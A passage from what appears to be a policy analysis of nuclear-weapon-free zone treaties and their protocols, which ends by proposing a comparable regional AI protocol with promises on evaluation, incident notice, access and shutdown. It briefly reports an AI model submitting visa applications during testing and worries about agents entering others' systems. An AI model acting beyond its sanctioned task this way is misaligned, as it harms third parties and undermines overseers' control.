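The South Pacific governments finished their protocols in August 1986, a year after the treaty. The Soviet Union and China signed within about six months. Neither had bases or test sites in the region, so they gave up little by signing and made the Western powers look bad.

France stayed out because joining would have meant promising to stop its nuclear tests on two atolls in French Polynesia, inside the zone, and it intended to continue them. Britain and the United States stayed out too. Mendenhall reports that the United States expected more zones and did not want to set a precedent of joining them, since that might weaken its policy of deterrence.

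In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of French tests after a three-year pause, which set off protests across the Pacific. That October, with the tests under way, France, Britain and the United States announced that they would sign the protocols in the first half of 1996. France carried out its last test on 27 January, and the three governments signed in Fiji on 25 March, so the test ban applied to France only after it had finished testing.

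Seventeen days later, when the African treaty opened for signature in Cairo, four of the five powers signed its protocols. Russia signed in November. Eight of the powers' 20 signatures on assurance protocols therefore date from 1996.

The African signatures, which the end of French testing doesn't explain, more likely resulted from the NPT conference of May 1995, where members had to decide how long the treaty would continue. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension and needed the support of the states without nuclear weapons, a large group that included most of Africa and the Pacific. The powers got the extension, along with a document that called for them to support the zones' protocols.

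### Central Asia and the US Senate

Central Asian governments met experts from the nuclear powers in Bishkek in July 1998, eight years before they signed their treaty. A dispute still arose over Article 12, which preserves members' rights and duties under earlier agreements. The United States, Britain and France feared that Russia could use a 1992 defence pact to bring nuclear weapons back. The five powers did not all sign until May 2014. Four of them then ratified within 16 months, faster than for any other zone.

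The United States is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that has not ratified the protocols to the South Pacific, African and Central Asian treaties. President Obama sent the South Pacific and African protocols to the Senate on 2 May 2011 and the Central Asian one on 27 April 2015, but the Senate has not approved any of them. Approval requires a two-thirds majority, and no later president has made the protocols a priority.

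An American signature has some value as a statement of policy, but it does not bind the United States to the negative security assurance. The zones' member states also have little leverage over the Senate. Pacific officials told Samuel and colleagues that they would like the United States to ratify but see little reason to press for it in the present diplomatic climate, since doing so could cause friction with Washington.

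### Transit, self-defence and other conditions

All five zone treaties forbid reservations, which are statements a state makes when signing or ratifying to limit what it accepts. In Latin America, the ban also covers the assurance protocol. The nuclear powers got around this by issuing interpretive declarations, which explain how a state reads a text and can have much the same effect as reservations.

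Declarations on transit mostly confirm what the treaties already allow. A nuclear power states that it expects to keep sending ships and aircraft through the region if the members involved agree or international law permits it. The declaration matters to the power's navy but takes little from members, who never won a ban on transit.

Declarations on self-defence narrow these promises further. France maintains that its protocols do not limit its right to defend itself under the UN Charter. Britain told the South Pacific states that its promise would not apply if one of them joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking Britain or its allies, or seriously breached its own commitments under the treaty. On the day the United States signed the African protocols, a White House official said the protocols would not limit American options if a member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. Libya,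 which had a chemical weapons programme, signed the treaty the same day.

Suppose a Pacific state sank a British frigate while fighting alongside a nuclear-armed ally. The protocol's text alone would bar Britain from threatening that state with nuclear weapons, but Britain's declaration would allow it. The exception covers one of the few situations in which Britain might conceivably want to make such a threat.

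The promise still rules out an unprovoked threat, and the duty not to help members violate the treaty remains, so Britain may not station its weapons on a member's soil even with that member's consent. But the legal gain is smaller than one might expect from 17 ratifications. All five powers had already made unilateral declarations in April 1995 about not using nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none, and all except China had attached conditions. The protocols made this political promise legally binding but left many of the exceptions in place.

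Some zones are still trying to get these conditions removed. In a February 2026 statement reproduced by the James Martin Center, OPANAL's 33 members again asked four of the six outside states that have joined the Tlatelolco protocols to revise or withdraw their declarations, which OPANAL considers "contrary to the letter and spirit of the Treaty". Samuel and colleagues suggest that the powers at least check whether caveats from an earlier strategic era still serve a purpose. This seems reasonable, though a power gains little by giving up an exception that does it no harm.

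### Diego Garcia

Diego Garcia, an island in the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, has a joint British and American military base. Britain separated the archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritius became independent, and Mauritius claims it. African governments support the claim, so the map attached to the Treaty of Pelindaba includes the islands, with a note that leaves the question of sovereignty open.

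Britain and the United States signed the African protocols but stated that they accepted no obligations for Diego Garcia. Russia objected to an American base inside a zone it was supposed to respect. When it ratified the protocols in 2011, it excluded the island from its own commitments.

Protocol I to the African treaty protects the treaty's members from nuclear attack, along with territories that belong to parties to Protocol III. Only France and Spain may sign Protocol III, so the wording of Protocol I doesn't cover Diego Garcia while Britain holds the island, although Mendenhall gives it as an example of territory the protocols protect.

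Leaving the question open let nearly everyone sign, but it may not stay open. In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would transfer sovereignty to Mauritius and keep the base on Diego Garcia under a 99-year lease. If the transfer takes effect, Mauritius, which in April 1996 became the first state to ratify Pelindaba, would have to prohibit the stationing of nuclear weapons on the island, though it could still allow visits by ships and aircraft carrying them. AFCONE, the African zone's commission, would be the natural body to take this up, but Samuel and colleagues found that it has no established procedure for dealing with outside states.

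### Why nobody has signed for Southeast Asia

The Bangkok treaty is more than 30 years old, but no nuclear power has signed its protocol. The main obstacle is a sentence that extends the negative security assurance to any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "within" the zone, which includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones. In the other zones, the assurance covers only attacks on members and, in two of them, on certain territories that outside states control.

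The United Nations explains that this would prohibit a power from using nuclear weapons from inside the zone against a target outside it. For example, a missile submarine in the South China Sea could not lawfully fire them at a country thousands of kilometres away. Nuclear powers rely on these submarines being able to hide almost anywhere, so they don't want to give up a large area of sea.

The South Pacific treaty shows that a large zone does not by itself keep nuclear powers from ratifying. Four have ratified its protocols, although the zone covers an enormous stretch of ocean. Most of the treaty's rules apply only to land, airspace and territorial waters, and the assurance protects members and certain territories from attack, wherever the weapon comes from. A nuclear power can therefore keep a submarine on patrol outside Fiji's territorial waters without breaking its commitments.

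The powers have other objections to the Bangkok text. Several states claim the same parts of the South China Sea, so a power could not be sure where its obligations began. The powers also worry that the text threatens the passage of nuclear-powered ships. The United States thinks the language on port visits is ambiguous and wants a right to be heard by the bodies that run the treaty. Under Article 14, members can meet to decide on measures against a power that breaks the protocol, but the article does not give that power a seat at the meeting. Central Asia's rules, by contrast, let members invite the nuclear powers to their meetings as observers.

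Earlier talks might have dealt with some of this. Samuel and colleagues heard the view that ASEAN had not consulted the nuclear powers closely enough before it concluded the treaty in 1995, and that this made everything afterwards harder. Governments are understandably reluctant to reopen a text for outsiders once they have signed and ratified it.

#### The signing that ASEAN called off

Direct talks between ASEAN and the nuclear powers resumed in 2011 after a long gap and led to plans for a signing in Phnom Penh in July 2012. Shortly beforehand, France, Britain and Russia said they would attach reservations concerning self-defence (France), future threats (Britain), and the passage of ships and aircraft (Russia). ASEAN called off the signing so that its members could study the reservations, which it has still not accepted.

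These reservations resembled conditions that other zones had accepted. ASEAN had a principled reason to refuse them, because a broad self-defence exception would have removed much of the protection the protocol promised. But refusing left its members with only the political assurances that every NPT member without nuclear weapons already had. A conditional protocol would probably have been better, since OPANAL has at least been able to dispute the exceptions with states that are legally bound by the rest of their commitments.

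ASEAN's procedures have made it harder to recover. The country chairing ASEAN leads the talks, but the chair changes every year, which leaves little time to learn a technical dispute about the law of the sea. Malaysia was chair in 2025, and the Philippines took over for 2026. Thailand, which keeps the treaty's official records, has tried to provide some continuity through its own talks with Britain, China and France.

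#### Where the offers stand

The five powers said in April 2019 that they were willing to resume consultations. Since then, China has made the most definite offer, pledging to sign without reservations, according to officials who spoke to Samuel and colleagues. The officials also mentioned a rumour of American interest but did not think any signature was close. The James Martin Center's list for March 2026 shows no signatures.

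ASEAN does not have to wait for all five nuclear powers, because the protocol takes effect separately for each one that ratifies it. China could go first, as it and the Soviet Union did in the South Pacific. Its promise would be valuable because it is the nearest nuclear power. But several ASEAN members have maritime disputes with China, and some may worry that a signing ceremony with China alone would look like taking sides against the United States.

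### Mongolia's political assurances

Mongolia lies between Russia and China and hosted Soviet bases during the Cold War, which made it a possible nuclear target. After declaring itself free of nuclear weapons in 1992, it looked into joining what became the Central Asian zone, but Samuel and colleagues report that geographic and legal obstacles prevented this. It then sought its own arrangement, including a treaty with its two neighbours and a role for the UN Security Council.

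The nuclear powers objected mainly to the precedent Mongolia's policy would set, because other single countries might ask for the same thing. Mongolia went ahead with a domestic law, in force since February 2000, that bans nuclear weapons from its territory, including in transit. That October, the five powers issued a joint statement on Mongolia's security.

In September 2012 Mongolia and the five powers issued parallel declarations. The powers affirmed their intent to respect Mongolia's status, repeated their general assurances of 1995, and said they would seek immediate Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Mongolia with nuclear weapons. They also described their declaration as "a political commitment only" that created no legal obligations by itself. China and Russia, unlike the other three, also reconfirmed binding commitments in their existing treaties with Mongolia.

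After 20 years of effort, Mongolia therefore has most of the wording of an assurance protocol without its legal force. A country acting alone can evidently win this much, but the nuclear powers reserved binding assurances for groups of countries. For Mongolia, the treaties with its neighbours may matter more than anything Paris or London could sign.

### Which features went with success

The table lists three features of each assurance protocol and the time from the treaty's signing to the protocol's fourth ratification.

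| Treaty | What the assurance covers | Talks with the powers before the text was final | Years to four ratifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Attacks on members | Yes | 7 |
| Rarotonga | Attacks on members and some outside states' territories | Mainly on the protocols | 12 |
| Bangkok | Attacks on members, and any use within or from the zone | Little | Not reached after 30 |
| Pelindaba | Attacks on members and some outside states' territories | Yes | 15 |
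| Central Asia | Attacks on members | Yes | 9 |

The two fastest protocols have the narrowest assurances. Samuel and colleagues think that Central Asia's restrictive definition of its territory made the negotiations easier, and a landlocked zone raises few questions about navies. No nuclear power has signed the one protocol whose assurance covers a large area of sea. Early talks also coincided with success, although Central Asia's experience shows that they don't guarantee agreement.

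Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since only one, Bangkok, failed outright. It had the widest assurance, the least consultation and a negotiator who changed every year, so nobody can tell which did the most damage. No region has combined a wide maritime assurance with early consultation, which would be a useful test. Individual disputes also explain some of the differences in speed. Without Russia's objection over Diego Garcia, Pelindaba might have had its fourth ratification in 2001, after five years instead of 15.

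Differences in treaty wording don't explain the American record either. The United States has not ratified the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa or Central Asia, and these regions are different enough that the cause is probably in Washington. According to Mendenhall, the nuclear powers' support generally declined as zones covered more of the world and moved closer to areas of strategic interest. That fits the American record and the Southeast Asian case, but it doesn't explain why the other four powers quickly ratified the protocol for Central Asia, which borders both Russia and China.

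A group of UN experts is preparing the first comprehensive study of the zones since the 1970s. In the speech *A new Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones*, the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), welcomed a discussion of the group's progress in May. The study is due at the General Assembly during the session that opened in September. The study would be especially useful if it recorded exactly what each power objected to and when that power changed its position.

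Having little to give up has better support than the other features as an explanation for why states signed, because it can explain why they signed the same zone's protocols at different times. The South Pacific zone's protocols and geography were the same in 1996 as in 1986. The Soviet Union and China signed early because they gave up almost nothing, and France signed once it had no more tests to carry out. This is encouraging for drafters who mainly want signatures, since they can ask for less or wait until a promise requires little of the signatory. But a French promise not to test in the Pacific would have been worth far more to the islanders in 1986 than in 1996.

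## Whether the zones changed what states did

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had all turned away from nuclear weapons before a zone treaty bound them. The treaties may have made those decisions harder to reverse, but they don't explain why the countries made them. The treaties seem to have changed the nuclear powers' conduct even less. The zones have more visibly influenced international law and how governments vote at the United Nations, including on the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

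### Would members have stayed without the bomb anyway?

No state has acquired nuclear weapons while bound by a zone treaty. That would probably be true even if the treaties had no effect, because most members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb.

Treaty members may start nuclear weapons programmes less often than outsiders because states that don't want the weapons are more likely to join. Suppose 100 states join a treaty and 20 stay out. Two of the members and ten of the outsiders want nuclear weapons, and half the states that want them start a programme, whether or not they have joined. One of the 100 members then starts a programme, compared with five of the 20 outsiders. Outsiders are 25 times as likely to start one, even though the treaty changed nothing.

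Researchers have tried to correct for this selection problem, but mostly for the NPT. *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation* (Rodriguez, 2019) reports that seven of 16 statistical studies linked the NPT to less proliferation, seven had mixed results and two found no relationship. Only one of the 16, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, accounted for which states choose to join. They estimated how likely each country was to join from factors such as its wealth, its ties to the superpowers and its record of joining other treaties, then paired each member with a non-member that had been about as likely to join and compared what the two did.

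By this method, joining the NPT made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The effect was about three times as large as that of having a long-standing rival. Rodriguez considers this the best study available but still finds the evidence weak, because so few countries have pursued the bomb that chance could account for much of the difference. Matching also accounts only for things researchers can observe. A government that had privately decided against nuclear weapons might look the same in the data as one that hadn't.

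Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the zones, and one would be harder to do. Nearly every zone member also belongs to the NPT, so a statistician would have to separate the effects of two treaties using a handful of weapons programmes. The histories of those programmes are better evidence than a statistical study would be.

### Four members that had a choice

The table gives the dates for the four zone members that Mendenhall lists as having gone some way towards nuclear weapons.

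| State | What it had | When it gave this up | Zone treaty | NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Enrichment plant without international inspection | 1990–1991 | Bound from 1994 | Joined 1995 |
| Brazil | Enrichment plant and an apparent test shaft | 1990–1991 | Bound from 1994 | Joined 1998 |
| South Africa | Six bombs | 1989–1991 | Ratified 1998, in force 2009 | Joined 1991 |
| Libya | Secret enrichment equipment and a bomb design | 2003 | Signed 1996, ratified 2005, in force 2009 | Joined 1975 |

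African governments had been calling for a zone since 1961, and South Africa's apartheid government built its bombs anyway. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered the bombs destroyed. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993. He said he gave them up because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Soviet threat had faded. He also wanted to end the country's isolation. Some observers suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black successor. None of these reasons involves the Treaty of Pelindaba, whose text was not finished until 1995.

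The treaty did bind later South African governments to a decision they had inherited. It bans even research on nuclear explosives, which the NPT does not explicitly prohibit. The ban may have some practical value, because South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, under IAEA safeguards, and still had people who knew how to use it.

The case that Tlatelolco influenced Argentina and Brazil is stronger, because the treaty existed throughout their nuclear programmes. But it did not stop Brazil's armed forces from enriching uranium in secret. Both countries drew back after military rule ended, and they were inspecting each other's nuclear facilities through ABACC before Tlatelolco bound either of them.

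The treaty probably helped bring them into the wider system. Both governments had long refused to join the NPT because it let five countries keep their weapons and forbade everyone else to have any. Tlatelolco put all its members under the same rules, and both accepted it before they accepted the NPT. The practical gain was modest, though, because their four-party agreement with the IAEA already provided for inspections.

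Libya is the most awkward case for the zones. It signed the Treaty of Pelindaba on the first day and went on buying enrichment equipment from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network for another seven years. It gave up its programme in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Pelindaba was not yet in force, but the NPT was, and Libya had been violating it.

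In each case, something other than the treaty led to the decision to stop, and the treaty made that decision more formal and more permanent. An agreement among states without frontier developers might do the same for France if France decided for its own reasons not to support frontier training. It would do little to dissuade France from a project it wanted.

### French tests in the Pacific

France carried out nearly 200 nuclear tests in Polynesia from 1966 to 1996. The region's governments objected for most of that time, so the case is a fair measure of what they could achieve.

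The South Pacific states had their clearest success before their zone treaty existed. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board. The court told France to avoid tests that spread fallout while the case was pending. France still tested in the atmosphere that year, but in 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground. The court then closed the case because it held that France's public statements were binding. Regional pressure probably hastened the change, although the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had given up atmospheric tests in 1963 and France was already preparing to follow.

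The Treaty of Rarotonga had no obvious effect on French testing in its first years. France carried out dozens of underground tests between 1985, when the treaty opened for signature, and April 1992, when President François Mitterrand suspended them. The Cold War had just ended, and Moscow had already declared its own pause.

In 1995, President Chirac began France's final series of nuclear tests, with up to eight explosions planned. The tests were mainly meant to check a new submarine warhead and collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. Consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, rioters burned part of Tahiti's airport, and the South Pacific Forum suspended its formal dialogue with France. Chirac stopped after six tests.

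Protest may have led France to cancel the last two nuclear tests it had planned in the South Pacific. But it does not explain why France stopped testing for good. Chirac had already promised to sign a global test ban, then under negotiation, and French weapons designers expected to manage without further explosions.

The zone's ban on testing still matters because the global ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, has never entered into force. Several of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The Rarotonga protocol that bans testing in the zone is in force for France, which could not legally reopen its old test site without first withdrawing from the protocol.

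### Nuclear weapons in the Falklands War

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and Britain assembled a fleet within days. Some of the ships already carried nuclear depth charges, which are bombs for destroying submarines. Unloading them would have delayed the fleet and been hard to hide, so the ships took them south. During the voyage, crews moved the depth charges on the smaller warships to the aircraft carriers and supply ships, where they were less likely to be lost in battle. The fleet carried about 30 of them, according to files that later became public.

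Britain had ratified both protocols to the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1969. The first required it to keep nuclear weapons out of the Falklands and their territorial waters, but not out of the open ocean around them, because the treaty's large outer zone did not apply until 2002. The Ministry of Defence maintains that no ship carried the weapons into the territorial waters of the islands or of any South American country.

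Neither protocol prohibited Britain from using nuclear weapons against Argentina. The second protects only states that the treaty binds, and Argentina had signed the treaty but not ratified it. That April, a British minister told the House of Lords there was no question of using nuclear weapons. But even without the treaty, Britain had strong reasons not to use them, since it could win with conventional weapons and its allies would have been appalled.

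During the Falklands War, Argentina complained to OPANAL about Britain's nuclear-powered submarines, one of which had sunk the cruiser *General Belgrano*. The treaty has no rules on submarine reactors, and OPANAL could do little more than record its members' concern. Argentine officials said their country was now free to build such submarines too.

The British government did not admit that the fleet had carried nuclear weapons until December 2003, after *The Guardian* pressed it for the documents. It also disclosed that some of the containers had been damaged in handling. Argentina's president, Néstor Kirchner, demanded an apology, and Britain replied that it had not broken the treaty.

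The treaty may have affected the route these weapons took, because British officials knew where its legal limits lay. But nobody outside the government could check where the weapons went, and Latin American governments did not learn about them until 21 years later. The end of the Cold War, rather than the treaty, later led Britain to remove the weapons from its ships. The United States announced in 1991 that it was removing short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships for the same reason, and Britain followed in 1992.

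### What the zones contributed to international law

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the use of nuclear weapons. Opponents of the weapons cited the zone treaties as evidence of a growing prohibition. The judges wrote that such treaties could be seen as foreshadowing a general ban on use but did not amount to one.

The judges also noted that members of the Latin American and South Pacific zones had not objected to the nuclear powers' interpretive declarations. Accepting them had weakened the members' legal argument, which helps explain why OPANAL is now campaigning to have the declarations withdrawn. An AI group would be wise to object in writing to any exceptions it disliked, even if it accepted the signature.

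### From the zones to the 2017 ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, forbids its members anywhere in the world to make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It grew out of a campaign about what nuclear explosions do to people, the subject of conferences hosted by Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014. According to IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026), a UN committee voted on 27 October 2016 to hold negotiations in 2017. Of the six countries that led the proposal, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa belonged to zones, while Austria and Ireland did not.

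In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. It now has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to the Associated Press story *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

Rodriguez found that 70% of the 79 states that had signed or ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 2019 already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Belonging to a zone may have persuaded governments to reject nuclear weapons, or those governments may have supported both the zones and the ban for the same reasons.

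*Regional socialization and disarmament preferences* tries to measure the influence of zone membership. It applies a program to 130 statements from the ban treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023, placing speakers on a scale according to their choice of words. The scale runs from treating disarmament as a humanitarian question to treating it mainly as a matter of security. In a regression on the 2022 statements, zone members stood nearer the humanitarian end than other states, allowing for wealth, military spending, democracy, armed conflict and closeness to the United States. When each zone is analyzed separately, only the Latin American and, less strongly, the African zone show this effect. These are the two zones with their own agencies, which fits the idea that regular meetings shape members' views.

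A weakness of the method is that the words "Tlatelolco" and "Latin America" move a speaker's score towards the humanitarian end, so a Latin American diplomat scores as more humanitarian just for mentioning the regional treaty. The result for Central Asia depends on Kazakhstan, the only member of that zone to speak. The study also covers only states that attended the meetings, and it measures what they said about nuclear weapons, not what they did. It is reasonable evidence that states in the Latin American and African zones talk about disarmament in a distinct way, but weaker evidence that the zone treaties caused this.

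Civil society groups also deserve part of the credit for the ban treaty. According to IPPNW, a federation of doctors' groups, campaigners divided the UN's member states among themselves before the 2016 vote and asked each delegate for a meeting. The zones had already produced a model text, diplomats who had worked on the subject for years, and many governments that were easy to persuade.

#### Why the nuclear powers accept one and reject the other

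A zone keeps nuclear weapons out of places where the five nuclear powers mostly don't need them. It leaves their arsenals intact, and they can attach conditions when they join its protocols. The ban treaty makes no exception for these powers. It also forbids members to rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, which affects NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Australia can belong to the South Pacific zone while under American nuclear protection, but it would have to give up that protection to join the ban treaty.

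In a joint statement that Rodriguez quotes, the five powers argue that the ban treaty could undermine the NPT and ignores the security problems that make states want nuclear weapons. They also deny that the ban treaty contributes to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The denial has a legal purpose, because a state that objects consistently while such a rule is forming can usually claim not to be bound by it.

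Rodriguez counted 40 countries whose policies the treaty would forbid, including those under an ally's protection, and gave a 5% chance that any of them would ratify it within five years. None of them did. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first conference to review the treaty, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters there that the conference had still had an effect. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had just widened its compensation law for test victims. The timing suggests the conference may have contributed, but veterans and Polynesians had campaigned for these measures for decades.

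Norway hosted the first humanitarian conference, then withdrew its support when the campaign began demanding a ban that its NATO allies opposed. It is now one of the two countries behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. If the Call led to negotiations on a binding ban, Norway and the other NATO members on the Call's list could face the same choice.

### If security gets worse

The best argument for the zones, made by Samuel and colleagues, is that they remove nuclear weapons from the options a frightened government would otherwise consider. A president who fears a neighbour, or whose ally offers to base missiles in the country, would first have to leave the treaty, explain this to the other members and wait out the notice period. Officials have no basing plans ready, and neighbours have less reason to make plans of their own, but these effects are easy to overlook because they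 are things governments don't do.

It should also grow as other restraints weaken. The UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* reports that in 2026 NPT members failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. Dean and colleagues point to renewed discussion of basing nuclear weapons abroad. Belarus is an example of how quickly a country without a zone treaty can change course. Its constitution had committed it to becoming free of nuclear weapons, but a referendum in February 2022 removed the clause, and Russia announced the next year that it would station weapons there. A treaty with several neighbours would have been slower to undo, but it might not have kept the weapons out, given how much Belarus depends on Russia.

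The two Koreas are the strongest evidence against this argument. Both had real reasons to want nuclear weapons, but in 1992 they agreed not to test, make, possess or deploy them, and not to enrich uranium. The agreement had most of what a zone treaty contains. They also agreed to inspect each other but never settled how, and North Korea broke the agreement by testing a bomb in 2006.

Critics can also apply the selection problem to whole regions, since zones exist where rivalries were mild or already fading. In 1974, Egypt and Iran proposed a zone for the Middle East and Pakistan proposed one for South Asia, but neither region has one. Mendenhall quotes a harsher criticism, that the treaties are "worse than mere scraps of paper" because a missile can reach a nuclear-free zone as easily as anywhere else.

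The critics seem to be right about where zones form and about what the treaties can do against a determined government such as North Korea, which wanted a bomb. They are less convincing about governments that are undecided or have recently changed their minds. Argentina and Brazil had stopped trusting their own militaries' plans and wanted to make that change last, so a treaty with inspections suited them well. If the same is true of AI, the best time to bind a government is while it has no frontier developer to defend, and the commitment should include inspections from the start.

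### The UN study

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 1 to commission the current expert study of the zones. The resolution allowed up to 25 experts, but the UN's money problems reduced the group to 15, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Britain, China, France and Russia each have an expert in the group, but the United States has none. The last of its three working sessions was provisionally set for July 2026, and the study does not appear to be public yet.

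Supporters of the zones hope to use the study. In *The proliferation we need*, López Lechuga urges states without nuclear weapons to treat it as a rare chance to strengthen the zones, link them and add new ones. The resolution asks the experts to assess existing and potential zones and recommend improvements, including for the Middle East. It does not specifically ask whether membership ever changed a government's mind about nuclear weapons, so the study may not settle that question when it is published.

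## What an AI protocol would ask, and who would sign it

In a negative security assurance, a nuclear power promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have agreed not to have them. The closest AI equivalent would be a promise not to attack members' computer systems with frontier models. But the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 were mostly accidents during companies' own tests, and much of what members need concerns products they buy. An AI protocol would therefore have to combine several promises.

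Members would also need something to offer in return. Zone members gave up the option of a bomb, but most members of an AI group would give up very little. They could offer the convenience of one evaluation that every member accepts. Companies seem to want this. The governments and companies that signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework".

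### Five promises a region could ask for

#### No release without independent evaluation

A company would promise not to offer a new frontier model in member states until outside experts had tested it. It would lose some sales and some control over its launch dates. Suppose it replaces its main model every six months, evaluation delays each launch by 30 days, and the member states provide 10% of its sales. The delay would take up about a sixth of the model's selling life in those states and cost at most 1.6% of the model's worldwide revenue. The true cost would be lower, because customers could keep paying for the previous model.

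Companies, rather than their governments, would have to promise to test models before selling them, since governments don't normally decide when OpenAI or Google launches a product. Members could spot a breach by comparing the models on sale with a list of tested ones, though they might not notice a superficial evaluation.

The US government tests some models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. But Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House planned to show its voluntary framework for vetting models only to participating companies. A ministry in Nairobi can't rely on a test without knowing what the testers looked for.

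The promise would restrict a developer much more if the model were open. Once the developer publishes the weights, people in the region can download them, so the developer would have to delay the release everywhere.

#### Notice of serious incidents

A company that reports an incident promptly gives up secrecy when publicity does the most damage, and may help people who want to sue. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A protocol could reduce this legal risk by stating that a notice is not an admission of liability.

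The nuclear precedent for reporting incidents comes from outside the zones. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. All five nuclear powers joined it. The convention is a better model for AI incidents than the negative security assurance, because it covers harm that nobody intended.

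Unreported AI incidents are harder to detect than fallout. A victim may notice an intrusion without learning that a model caused it. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman describes an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing. That incident prompted the first action by President Trump's AI task force. A foreign government would want to hear just as quickly if a model had reached its visa office.

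The company must sign because it holds the logs. It could build on the reporting California already requires, which is notice of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A government that receives such reports could also promise to pass on those that affect members.

#### No attacks on members' systems

Only a state can promise that its armed forces and intelligence services won't attack. The large powers would almost certainly refuse to give up spying. They might promise not to disrupt hospitals or power grids in peacetime, because in 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Some would probably add exceptions for self-defence, as they did with the nuclear protocols.

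A breach would be hard to prove because even when investigators can trace an attack to a government, they may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote the commands. The promise should therefore cover these attacks whatever tools the attacker uses, since disabling a hospital does the same harm with or without AI.

Companies would need to make a different promise, to keep their agents out of members' systems during testing. They would have to pay for secure test environments, and their tests might be less realistic.

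#### Continued access to models once adopted

A country that relies on a foreign model to run its tax office or clinics can lose access if the company retires the model or the company's government forbids the sale. A promise of continued access would be closer to the zone members' interest in peaceful nuclear technology than to a security assurance.

The company would have to keep old models running on chips it wants for new ones, and its government would give up a way to pressure members. Members would notice a breach immediately, because the service would stop. Both the company and its government would have to sign, since a company can't lawfully supply a model its government has forbidden it to export.

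No American president is likely to give up that power, so a long notice period may be the most that members can get. Members could use open models for their most important services and keep their own copies of those models.

#### The ability to shut a model down

A company would promise to keep the ability to stop every copy of a model that the company itself runs. This would require some engineering work but restrict the company little, since it would presumably want that ability anyway. Without a test, outsiders would not know whether the mechanism worked until someone needed it. A yearly drill, in which an observer watches the company stop a model, would provide some evidence. Only the company would need to sign this promise, but the promise can't cover copies of an open model on other people's computers.

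A duty to shut a model down can conflict with a duty to keep it available. If a hospital depends on a model, the company will hesitate to switch it off even when it should. A protocol would need to specify which duty comes first, and members would need a fallback for essential services.

### Why companies have to sign, and what a signature is worth

Private contractors helped build the nuclear arsenals, but governments decided where to put the weapons and whether to use them. A government's signature therefore covered the conduct that worried countries in the zones. AI companies, however, own their models, set the release dates and decide what to test. If the US government promised that every model would be evaluated, it would need a law or the companies' consent to keep that promise.

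Only states and international organisations can conclude an ordinary treaty, so companies can't become parties to one. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1974 that France was bound by its public statements about nuclear testing, but that rule applies to states, so a chief executive who signs a declaration beside a president takes on no duty under international law.

The signature may still matter in national courts. Regulators in many countries can penalise a company that misleads customers about its safety practices, and a judge in a negligence case might treat a pledge as evidence of what a careful developer would do. A vague pledge is of little use for either purpose.

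A contract would be much firmer. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Over 200 clothing companies then signed an agreement with trade unions to support inspections and repairs at their suppliers' factories. The agreement let the unions take a company to binding arbitration, which they did twice. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million.

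AI companies could sign a similar contract with a group of states. But the clothing companies had strong reasons to sign after their customers saw a disaster on television, and AI companies have not yet faced comparable pressure.

### The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026

The nearest thing to an AI protocol is the text that France launched as the Paris Call, which governments and companies signed together. The Dutch government lists nine of each:

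- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face from the United States, and Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs from elsewhere.

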